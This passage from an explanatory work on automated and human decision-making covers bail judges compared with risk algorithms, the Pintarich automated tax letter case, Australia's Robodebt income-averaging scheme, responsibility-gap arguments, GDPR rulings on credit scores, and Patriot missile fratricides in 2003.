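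Comparing judges with a statistical model requires dealing with missing data, because only people whom a judge released could miss a court date. Suppose judges release young first offenders only if a parent comes to the hearing, but nobody records whether a parent came. Nearly all of those released return to court. An algorithm trained on these records would predict that young first offenders are safe to release and recommend releasing the rest too, and nobody could detect the mistake from the data.

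Differences between judges help solve the problem. Courts assign cases more or less by chance among the judges on duty, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. A lenient judge might release 90 out of every 100 defendants and a strict one 80. The algorithm picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain, and we compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. We know the outcome for everyone in both groups because the judges released them all. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 missed court, it chose its extra detentions better than the strict judge did.

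Kleinberg and colleagues compared an algorithm's bail decisions with those of groups of judges, and the algorithm performed better. Judges released nearly half of the defendants the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released then failed to appear in court. In a citywide simulation, using the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without changing the number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime.

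The citywide figures are less certain than the comparison of lenient and strict judges. The algorithm would release some people whom judges had detained, and Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how those people would have behaved from similar people whom judges had released. Those estimates could be too optimistic, because judges may have released people partly for reasons missing from the data, such as parents attending the hearing. The simulation also has the algorithm make the decisions, whereas courts that adopt a score normally leave the decision with the judge.

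### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

Angelova and colleagues studied judges who have a score and may depart from it. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain.

A judge may override the algorithm because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers, which reflects different values and doesn't make her a bad predictor. To account for this, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 85 per cent of defendants, they ask how many would have missed court or been rearrested had the city released the 85 per cent with the lowest risk scores. A judge who keeps the algorithm's ranking and only moves the cut-off will match it exactly, so she can do better or worse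 only by ranking people differently.

They also had no outcomes for detained defendants. For all defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the share of her released defendants who got into trouble, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%. Because cases are assigned to judges at random, the end of that line estimates the risk in the whole group.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. About 69 per cent did worse than if they had picked the same number of people at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. The 90 per cent figure is the same in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. It is a share of judges, so it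 doesn't mean that nine in ten overrides were wrong.

According to the working paper, releasing every defendant would lower the city's misconduct rate among released people from 15.9 to 14.7 per cent. It would also increase the number of incidents. Judges released only 83 per cent of defendants, so about 13 per cent of all defendants committed misconduct, compared with 14.7 per cent if everyone were released.

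The 10 per cent figure for the best judges is also uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from almost no judges to more than a fifth. Angelova and colleagues also apply the label "high-skill" generously, to any judge with more than a one-in-ten chance of beating the algorithm. Still, skill seems to be real, because judges' results in the first half of the period predicted their results in the second half fairly well.

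High-skill and low-skill judges overrode equally often. Experience, sex, race, party and a law degree did not detectably predict which group a judge was in, though former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. Both groups used the facts in the score in nearly the same way but differed in how they used other information. Angelova and colleagues built models of the judges' decisions from the facts in the score. Low-skill judges did worse than the models of themselves, as Goldberg's psychologists had, while high-skill judges did better, which means their departures from the models contained real information.

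The low-skill judges misjudged which facts mattered. They were more reluctant than the others to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted much. They were more willing to release people whose files contained a warning from the pretrial officer, which did predict trouble. After a hearing for someone arrested for serious violence while on release, low-skill judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer of the unrelated defendants who came before them over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rates hardly changed. In a survey, the high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and the low-skill judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race.

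Some of the high-skill judges' success may come from the conditions they set rather than from better prediction. They ordered supervision 12.8 percentage points more often than the others, and conditions on drugs or alcohol 9.3 points more often, whereas the low-skill judges relied more on money bail. If supervision and treatment keep people out of trouble, the high-skill judges were partly choosing better actions, like the bank employee who thought of texting the customer. The study treats the decision as a choice between release and detention, so it can't separate the effect of these conditions from better prediction.

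The judges also had little chance to discover a decisive fact that the model lacked. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The defendant then appeared by video from jail for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. The result is strong evidence about overrides made this way, but weaker evidence about what a judge could do with half an hour and a defence lawyer who knew the case.

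### What a recommendation does to a judge

An algorithm's recommendation may change a judge's decision even when it adds no new information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compares Kentucky bail cases in which the judge received an explicit recommendation with cases in which the judge did not, though the defendants had the same algorithmic risk. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. A 2024 draft put the increase at 50 per cent, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

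In that draft, Albright (2024) suggests that recommendations give judges "reputational cover". If a judge releases a defendant on her own initiative and he attacks somebody, the newspapers will blame her. If the algorithm recommended release, she can share the blame with it. The judge still signs the order, but part of the accountability moves to a tool that nobody can question at an inquiry. Whether this is bad depends on how fear of blame had affected her decisions. A judge who detained low-risk people to protect herself may now release them, as she thought right all along.

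Recommendations can also push judges toward detention. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models a recommendation as a default, where departing from it has a downside in itself, as when a judge hesitates to overrule a high-risk score. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention.

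People may also interpret the same kind of score differently for different defendants. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read short accounts of invented cases, some with an estimate of the defendant's risk of reoffending. The estimate lowered the chance of incarceration for affluent defendants from 59.5 to 44.4 per cent and raised it for poor ones from 45.8 to 61.2 per cent. The reversal may be smaller in real cases, but testing the algorithm alone would not have revealed this difference in how judges used the estimates.

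### Mistakes and mercy

All these comparisons assume that judges are trying to prevent what the score predicts. If judges have other aims, what looks like a mistake may reflect different priorities. Sentencing is a clear example, because the law lets judges pursue several aims at once. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing and found no robust evidence that they reduced reoffending. One reason was that judges remained lenient with young offenders, who had high risk scores. Youth makes people more likely to reoffend, but many judges also think it makes them less to blame. An algorithm that scores only risk would count this leniency as an error.

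Bail is a better test because judges are allowed a narrower aim. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, the law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. Judges might still have cared more about violence than about missed court dates, so the researchers repeated the analysis for each outcome separately and then weighted offences by their estimated cost to society. On the weighted measure, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise found that their algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities.

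Angelova and colleagues also considered whether low-skill judges were giving up accuracy for racial fairness. About a third of all judges had smaller racial disparities than the algorithm among defendants who posed the same risk. But more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so a preference for fairness does not explain the low-skill judges' poor results.

To test for other private aims, the study compared judges with the algorithm within groups of defendants, defined by race, age, education and seriousness of charge. A judge who is merciful to the young will release more of them, but she should still release the safest of them first. At least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group. The test cannot detect aims based on other characteristics. If a judge releases a woman because she has small children at home, or a man because he would lose his job, the study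 counts any resulting trouble against the judge.

Using a more cautious method, Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. He counts a mistake only when a judge's decisions could not be explained by any of a wide range of possible preferences and private information. The 20 per cent is therefore a minimum, and it describes a different city, so it is compatible with the 90 per cent. The gap between the two figures gives some idea of how much the estimates depend on assumptions about judges' aims.

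The reaction to unrelated arrests is harder to explain by judges' values. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift, and a value that lasts only a few shifts is a poor reason to keep a stranger in jail, though a judge might say that the violent case reminded her how terrible such crimes are. Noise is therefore the better explanation for at least part of the low-skill judges' results. For a judge who releases mothers, the study shows only that she departed from the law's aim, as Angelova and colleagues acknowledge. Whether the law should have that aim is a question of values, which can't be settled by looking at the score or her record.

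The Criminal Justice Agency, a non-profit organisation in New York City, had supported the construction of a new algorithm there, as Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) acknowledge. But under a state reform that took effect in January 2020, people arrested for most nonviolent offences went free without bail, whatever their risk. Dressel, who had compared laypeople with algorithms, told Yale Scientific that nobody should lose their liberty before a fair trial because of a prediction, an objection that a more accurate score would not resolve.

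### The defendant's part in the decision

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that debates about human oversight focus too much on the person who decides. Ji thinks we should ask not only whether a judge or doctor uses the system sensibly, but also whether the person affected still has room to "understand, question, and reshape" the decision. The argument is philosophical, with no data on courts, and mostly concerns choices that shape a whole life, such as a career. But people can also lose a job or a home after a few weeks in jail, so the argument extends fairly easily to bail.

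By this standard, the mid-Atlantic city's short video hearings did badly, although its judges were in full control. The prosecutor almost never attended, and the public defender said little of substance. A defendant had no real opportunity to explain that his phone had been cut off the week before, or that the out-of-state address was his mother's. The judge's power to override could help him only if she asked about such details.

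A score could give a defendant more or less room to contest a bail decision. Points for age and past convictions are easy to check, so a lawyer with the list could show that the court had counted somebody else's conviction. It is harder to show that a judge's impression rests on a mistake like that. But a defendant can't change his age at first arrest, and correcting the score doesn't let him argue that his sick father should count for more than the score. To make that argument, he needs somebody who will listen and has the authority to depart from the score.

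The demand that a person hear the defendant's objection can conflict with accuracy. If most judges' overrides make predictions worse, a city that wants fewer missed court dates has a reason to restrict them, but the defendant may then lose the only person who could have heard his objection. The city could restrict overrides made from the file alone and allow them after a hearing at which the defendant has a lawyer and the judge must give reasons. None of the bail studies tested that arrangement. It would cost more than a five-minute video call, and judges might still be swayed by a sad story that has no bearing on whether the defendant will return to court. But the defendant would have a chance to speak, and the judge would have a better chance of learning about an unusual fact that makes the model's prediction wrong.

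## A tax letter and a welfare debt scheme: automated decisions in Australian government

A defendant at a bail hearing sees a judge, if only on a screen, but many government decisions reach people only as a letter, after an official has typed a few figures into a form or a computer has compared two databases. In Australia, a man paid the sum requested in one such letter from the tax office, then learned from a court that nobody had made the decision the letter seemed to contain. During his dispute with the tax office, the government was also using a welfare scheme called Robodebt to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people on evidence that couldn't show they owed it.

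### The letter nobody read

Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told him he owed 1,156,787.72 Australian dollars, of which about $821,000 was tax and about $335,000 was interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest, and the request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart.

The Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) gives both men's accounts of their telephone call in early December. Pintarich remembered Celantano saying that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for this in writing to show his bank. Celantano wrote in his note of the call that the office wanted the tax in full "whilst we consider the remission" of the interest. Both accounts could be accurate, because one man may have been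 thinking of the tax and the other of the whole debt.

Celantano then entered some details into one of the office's many template letters, and the system produced a letter dated 8 December. In it, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January and called this a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out, and he couldn't later explain how the sentence about interest got into it. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed the money from his bank and paid on the last day allowed.

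In May 2015 the tax office refused to cancel most of the interest and demanded $344,604.90. Its statements of account had shown a growing balance all along, which might have made Pintarich or his accountant suspicious. In August the office told him that the December letter "was issued in error". The following May it cancelled part of the interest, partly because it had wrongly told him that the lump sum would settle the debt. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the December letter had already cancelled the interest and that the office had no power to decide the matter again.

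### A decision needs a conclusion

Pintarich lost before a single judge, then lost his appeal two to one. His attempt to take the case to the High Court also failed, according to LegalWise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*.

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, the majority on appeal, agreed with him that, on the letter's natural reading, the lump sum would settle both the tax and the interest. But they held that Celantano had not made a decision to cancel the interest, because such a decision requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as some outward expression of it. He had not reached a conclusion about the interest, partly because he mistakenly believed he could cancel no more than $75,000, when he had authority to cancel all of it. As AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains, the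 majority took this two-part test from Justice Finn's reasoning in an earlier immigration case. The dispute in that case, though, was about when the decision maker's conclusion became final, and nobody doubted that he or she had reached one.

The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair and might make official letters less reliable. But they thought such circumstances were unlikely to arise often, and that an agency would usually need evidence before it could disown a letter.

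Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had been given the request, had authority to grant it, and meant to send a letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter and signs the typed version without noticing a mistake. A court order is also a decision even if it doesn't say what the judge intended, although there are procedures for correcting it. Kerr's test would not cover a tax demand sent by a dog catcher, which the recipient could safely ignore.

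Kerr also thought the majority's description of a decision was going out of date. Government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and people were involved only when somebody asked for a review. A statute on business names expressly let computer programs make decisions that were treated as the agency's own. Kerr wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static", and he doubted that cases like Pintarich's would remain rare.

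The majority's test conflicts with the idea that the same decision process can run in people, organisations or machines. Suppose the tax office had software that read each request, checked it against the legal criteria and cancelled the interest if the request met them. The software would carry out every step of the decision loop, but if "mental" means human, there would be no decision under the majority's test. The majority did not have to rule on such a system, and they accepted that their general statement might not fit every legal issue.

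Pintarich's case is a poor test of whether machines can decide, because the template program only combined a few figures with standard text. Neither the officer nor the computer had weighed the request, so someone who believes that machines can decide could accept the majority's result and object only to the word "mental". Kerr's disagreement goes beyond that word. He thinks an agency can have made a decision, and have to answer for it, even if its officer never reached the conclusion in the letter.

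Kerr's approach seems better at letting people know where they stand. Only the tax office could have known what its officer was thinking or checked the letter before it went out. One objection is that other taxpayers would bear the cost if every clerical slip bound the office. The law has other ways to deal with reliance on a mistaken promise, including contract and estoppel (a doctrine that can stop someone going back on a statement that another person has relied on). Pintarich's lawyers tried to add arguments from both, but all three judges agreed that it was too late.

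The majority's test could also harm people whom an automated system treats badly. Somebody who asks a court to review a decision normally has to show that one was made. If a computer refuses a benefit and no official has thought about the case, the agency might argue that there is no decision to review.

### Twenty-six equal fortnights

Robodebt began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran until late 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry that reported in July 2023, traced it to a Department of Human Services proposal to recover supposed overpayments dating as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The department compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported to it with those their employers had reported to the tax office.

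Australian benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records typically showed a total for the year. The department therefore did not know when the person had earned the money. Under Robodebt, it assumed that people earned the same amount every fortnight. This assumption was a prediction in the broad sense, and usually a bad one for people who moved in and out of work.

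Suppose Mia earns $26,000 from July to December, then nothing from January to June. She claims benefits only in those last six months and truthfully reports no income. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her earnings come to $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is $500 a fortnight, the first $100 of earnings doesn't reduce it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. An income of $1,000 a fortnight would then reduce the benefit by $450, and over 13 fortnights Mia would seem to owe $5,850. Suppose Dan earns the same $26,000 in the same months but claims benefits while he is working and falsely reports no income.

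| | Mia | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings over the year | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Fortnights on benefits | 13 | 13 |
| Income reported in each of them | $0 | $0 |
| Actual income in each of them | $0 | $2,000 |
| Income after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Real overpayment | $0 | $6,500 |
| Overpayment calculated by averaging | $5,850 | $5,850 |

Averaging gives the honest claimant and the dishonest one the same debt, and the amount is wrong for both. The annual total doesn't show when each of them worked, so somebody has to find that out. No adjustment to the formula could correct the debts without that information.

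Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, analysed the scheme for the commission. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, he points out that people who don't work standard full-time hours are unlikely to have stable earnings, particularly students, whose academic year straddles two tax years. He warned about the mistake in 2017, but thought then that "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

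Averaging also tended to flag the people it worked worst for. A recipient with steady pay who reported it correctly would show no discrepancy, but one who had worked for only part of the year could show a large one without having done anything wrong. So even if averaging had been roughly right for most of the population, it could have been badly wrong for most of the people it flagged.

### What compliance officers used to check

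Before Robodebt, the department also compared these records, but it treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. The commission described the old process in a passage reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023). Each year the department selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer reviewed each file and contacted the recipient to see whether there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. The department might raise a debt only after these steps.

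In Mia's case, the officer would probably have learned from one phone call that she had stopped work in December. The officer's job was to apply a general pattern (a discrepancy suggests an overpayment) by checking whether it held for her.

Under Robodebt, the department could raise a debt from the tax data even if neither the recipient nor the employer had confirmed it. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) reports that the commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them during the online phase. The software could not depart from its fixed business rules. The commission called it "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

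Recipients now had to show that the calculation was wrong. Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* describes this shift in the burden of proof, and how the system raised debts automatically and could add a 10 per cent penalty. In the simplified example, the penalty would increase Mia's false debt to $6,435.

Asking recipients made some sense, because Mia knew when she had worked and asking her was cheaper than having an officer search for the answer. But she could only ask an employer for pay records that a compliance officer could require it to produce. She might need payslips from five years earlier, perhaps from a café that had since closed. If she had moved house and never received the letter, she couldn't correct anything. The department had passed the work of noticing exceptions to people who often lacked the means to do it, and it treated their silence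 as evidence that they owed the debt.

### Discretion moves to the designers

The Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis had described a similar change in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). In a street-level bureaucracy, officials such as caseworkers and police officers deal with people directly and have some freedom in each case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, they still handle cases, but a computer form limits what they can record and decide. In a system-level bureaucracy, software processes nearly all cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff mostly build the system, manage it or answer questions from the public. Bovens and Zouridis used Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples.

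They argued that discretion survives this process but moves to the people who turn legislation into software. A statute may give a larger grant to students who live away from home, but somebody has to decide whether a student who goes home every weekend qualifies. A designer now decides this once for everyone, whereas a caseworker used to decide it for each student.

Their account explains much of what happened in Robodebt. The people who designed and approved the scheme framed the problem when they chose to treat annual tax data as the main evidence of income and an unexplained discrepancy as a debt. They also made a value judgment, because any such scheme has to accept some false debts to recover real ones. A bank that refuses suspicious payments has to consider the harm of turning away an honest customer, but Robodebt operated as if a false accusation did almost no harm. In *Final report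 of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the prime minister, Albanese, quoted the commission as saying that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

It is less clear that anyone consciously weighed that harm. In the report's preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes calls averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" and remarks on how little interest there seems to have been in the scheme's legality. Designers can build a value judgment into software without anyone deliberately making it, if they count the money they expect to recover and leave out the harm to people who owe nothing.

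In other ways, Robodebt was worse than the change Bovens and Zouridis described. The system designers they described had to interpret the law, whereas Robodebt's averaging rule did not comply with it. Robodebt also shifted part of the officers' work to recipients, who had to find the exceptions themselves. Calling the responsible people "designers" may suggest that programmers were to blame, although the department proposed the scheme and the social services minister put it forward as a budget measure.

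Several recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) were meant to restore knowledge that the scheme had lost. The commission recommended that Services Australia, which now runs welfare payments, consult front-line staff while designing new programs and give them a way to report problems afterwards. If officials intend to exclude a group of people from a compliance program, they should normally include in the technical specification how the software will exclude them. The commission also wanted to stop markers that identify vulnerable people from expiring automatically, so that staff would have to contact the person before removing a marker. These measures would improve prespecified judgment, but they rely on somebody anticipating the exception or noticing it later.

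### The cost, and what has changed since

The government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people over four and a half years, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Albanese put the number of victims at more than 500,000.

In September 2019 the solicitor-general, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, told Services Australia that averaged tax data "cannot, without more, support a conclusion" that someone had been overpaid, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Late that year the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful.

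The solicitor-general objected to the evidence, and the objection would have applied equally if an official had done the division by hand. Robodebt therefore partly supports McCarthy's reply to Weizenbaum that when a program gives wrong answers because of a wrong assumption, the assumption is at fault. But automation made the assumption much more harmful. An officer who had to telephone each recipient would have kept hearing that people had worked for only part of the year, and could not have issued false debts nearly as fast.

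Class actions have since helped raise the scheme's total cost to the government to more than $2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). A court approved a further settlement in June 2026. About 125,000 people were due to receive compensation exempt from tax and income tests under new arrangements, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Without the exemption, compensation for a false debt could have reduced a person's benefits. OPAX's parliamentary record, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), shows that the bill passed in September. Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reported that the company that had funded the litigation was meanwhile appealing over its own share.

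Reform of automated decisions has been slower. The commission recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for them. Under it, people affected would have a clear way to seek a review, departments would explain in plain language how their systems worked, and outside experts could inspect the business rules and algorithms. An outside expert who had seen the averaging rule could have found the fault in minutes. The commission also proposed a body to monitor and audit such systems. None of these measures would require an official to look at a case before the letter went out.

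In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 recommendations it counted, at least in principle, according to Services Australia. For automated decisions, this meant promising to consider a legal framework and an auditing agency, iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported. An opinion article in The New Daily (April 2026) said that neither existed yet. It also criticised newer assessment programs in which a tribunal can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. If that is right, an applicant can get a hearing without meeting anyone who can change the result.

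The legal scholar Terry Carney is somewhat more positive about the reforms. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that they protect individual rights better than before and have some untested potential to address harms to whole groups. But he argues that they do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

### Who answers for the result

Robodebt also shows how explaining a calculation differs from justifying a decision. An official could have told Mia exactly how the computer arrived at $5,850, but this would have given her no reason to believe she owed it.

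*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) divides accountability into responsibility, answerability and exposure to sanctions. Answerability requires somebody able and willing to give the reasons for a decision, and somebody entitled to ask for them. In one example, a poorly trained personnel officer ranks job applicants with software that isn't suited to the post. She can honestly say that the software seemed the fairest method in the time she had. Her managers set the time limit and decided on her training, but the applicants have no right to question them, and blaming the officer would not produce the missing reasons.

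Loi and Spielkamp stress that such problems don't depend on software too complicated to understand. Robodebt supports their point, because its calculation relied on dividing by 26, which anyone can do. The difficulty was that many people had a part in the scheme and none of them had to justify a particular debt to the person who received it. Working out individual responsibility afterwards took a lot of work. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) published a report of more than 440 pages on the conduct of six people whom the royal commission had referred to it.

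Philosophers use "responsibility gap" for a more specific problem. Under a definition List takes from Johannes Himmelreich, a gap exists when something with minimal agency does harm, no person is fully responsible for it, and a person who had done the same thing would have been responsible. List's example from before AI is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. A learning machine could create the same kind of gap if its makers, owners and operators were all careful but it still did harm that none of them could have predicted.

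Robodebt's software did what people had told it to do, the harm was easy to foresee, and the government eventually paid, so the scheme was not a gap of this kind. As with the ferry company, the failure was spread through an organisation, but here the courts could hold the organisation itself liable.

To prevent responsibility gaps, List proposes that regulators license autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the system itself is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on full responsibility. A system would be fit if it could make moral judgments about its choices and act on them, had the information it needed to do so, and had control over what it did. Either arrangement might need insurance or other funds to compensate victims. Where a responsible machine is unrealistic, List suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm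 even without being at fault. He wants to stop companies from using "the algorithm did it" to escape the consequences of risky decisions.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List, objects to both conditions. Building a moral machine may be impossible, and waiting for one could keep useful systems off the market. If regulators ban a program that diagnoses illness more accurately than doctors because it lacks moral judgment, patients get less accurate diagnoses. Regulators could instead monitor the program's performance and withdraw it if it became dangerous.

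The comment objects that transferring liability blames the wrong people. List starts from cases in which no human is fully responsible, yet his remedy makes some human fully liable. It might be fair to impose liability as a condition of selling the system, since nobody has to sell it, but the comment answers that somebody must still show who could justifiably accept the role. Company directors have agreed to take on certain duties, but there is no equally obvious person to accept liability for a machine that keeps changing after it leaves its developer. If the company that made it pays, the result is ordinary corporate liability. A no-fault insurance scheme could compensate patients without holding anybody liable.

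The objection is strong against making an individual programmer or nurse pay for an accident that neither could have prevented. It is weaker against holding a company liable when it profits from the system and can insure itself, since liability need not imply blame. Answering for a harm also includes explaining it, which the insurance proposal would leave out. A patient compensated from a fund may still not know why the machine missed her tumour, or whether it will miss the next patient's.

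List's first condition gives more weight to reasons. He borrows Philip Pettit's word "conversable" for an agent that people can challenge with moral reasons and that can give reasons in return. But Robodebt suggests that being conversable is not enough. A government department has lawyers, complaints procedures and officials who can discuss right and wrong, so it is about as conversable as an organisation can be. The department that ran Robodebt still kept the scheme going for more than four years. A licence would have to test whether objections change what a system or organisation does.

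### A credit score as a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

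The rule seems easy to avoid if one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. In the SCHUFA case, a German credit agency gave a bank a score for somebody whose loan application then failed. When the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score, it gave only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating such a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could refuse to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender might not know how the score worked. The court treated a calculated probability as a decision without asking whether anyone had gone through a mental process, so its view is much closer to Justice Kerr's than to the majority's in Pintarich's case.

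The ruling depends on how lenders use the score. If a bank officer seriously considers other evidence and often departs from the score, the score may not count as the decision. An officer who always follows the score would make little difference, but an applicant may find it hard to prove which kind of officer handled her case.

In February 2025, in a case about the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough. That November, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make fully automated decisions. Under the proposal, a lender could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. The draft kept applicants'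 right to contest the result and have a person review their case, but that review would come only after an automated refusal.

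## Air defence and targeting: judgment under time pressure in the military decision loop

An air defence crew can't undo the destruction of the wrong aircraft, so any judgment has to be made in the minute or so before launch, or somebody must have already built it into the machine and the rules. The Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, is an unusually well-documented example. In the first weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three men aboard the two aircraft.

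### One minute to decide

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at the battery. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

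The crew could check very little in that time. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into this battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and knew little about what else was flying. They fired, as the rules on self-defence allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

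The inquiry named eight contributory factors, most of which arose well before that minute. Programmers had given the computer very broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, based on the many types available around the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Instructors had trained the crew to recognise generic threats, with little attention to false alarms, and taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The procedures for returning aircraft did not account for the locations of the Patriot batteries. US Central Command, which ran the war, emphasised the failed transponder and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

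After this, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Batteries put their launchers on standby, so that the computer could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this precaution failed. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 while searching for the nonexistent missile.

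A person had therefore made a decision just before the launch, as the commanders intended, but he thought he was deciding whether the launchers should be ready, not whether to fire. He made this mistake because he either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure.

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode's firing logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Anyone fighting off a nuclear attack would accept a high risk of shooting at the wrong object. The Patriot worked much lower, among friendly aircraft, where that risk mattered far more. This is a general hazard of prespecified judgment. The values behind a rule may suit the situation it was written for, but people can then apply the rule in another situation without weighing the outcomes again.

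### Automation bias, and what the crews could have known

General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the laboratory how operators could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) identifies the problem as automation bias, or over-reliance on automation. Operators with this bias monitor the machine less closely and follow its recommendations without thinking when they have to decide. Stress makes the bias worse. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) cites research suggesting that people defer to machines more when a task is demanding and time is short.

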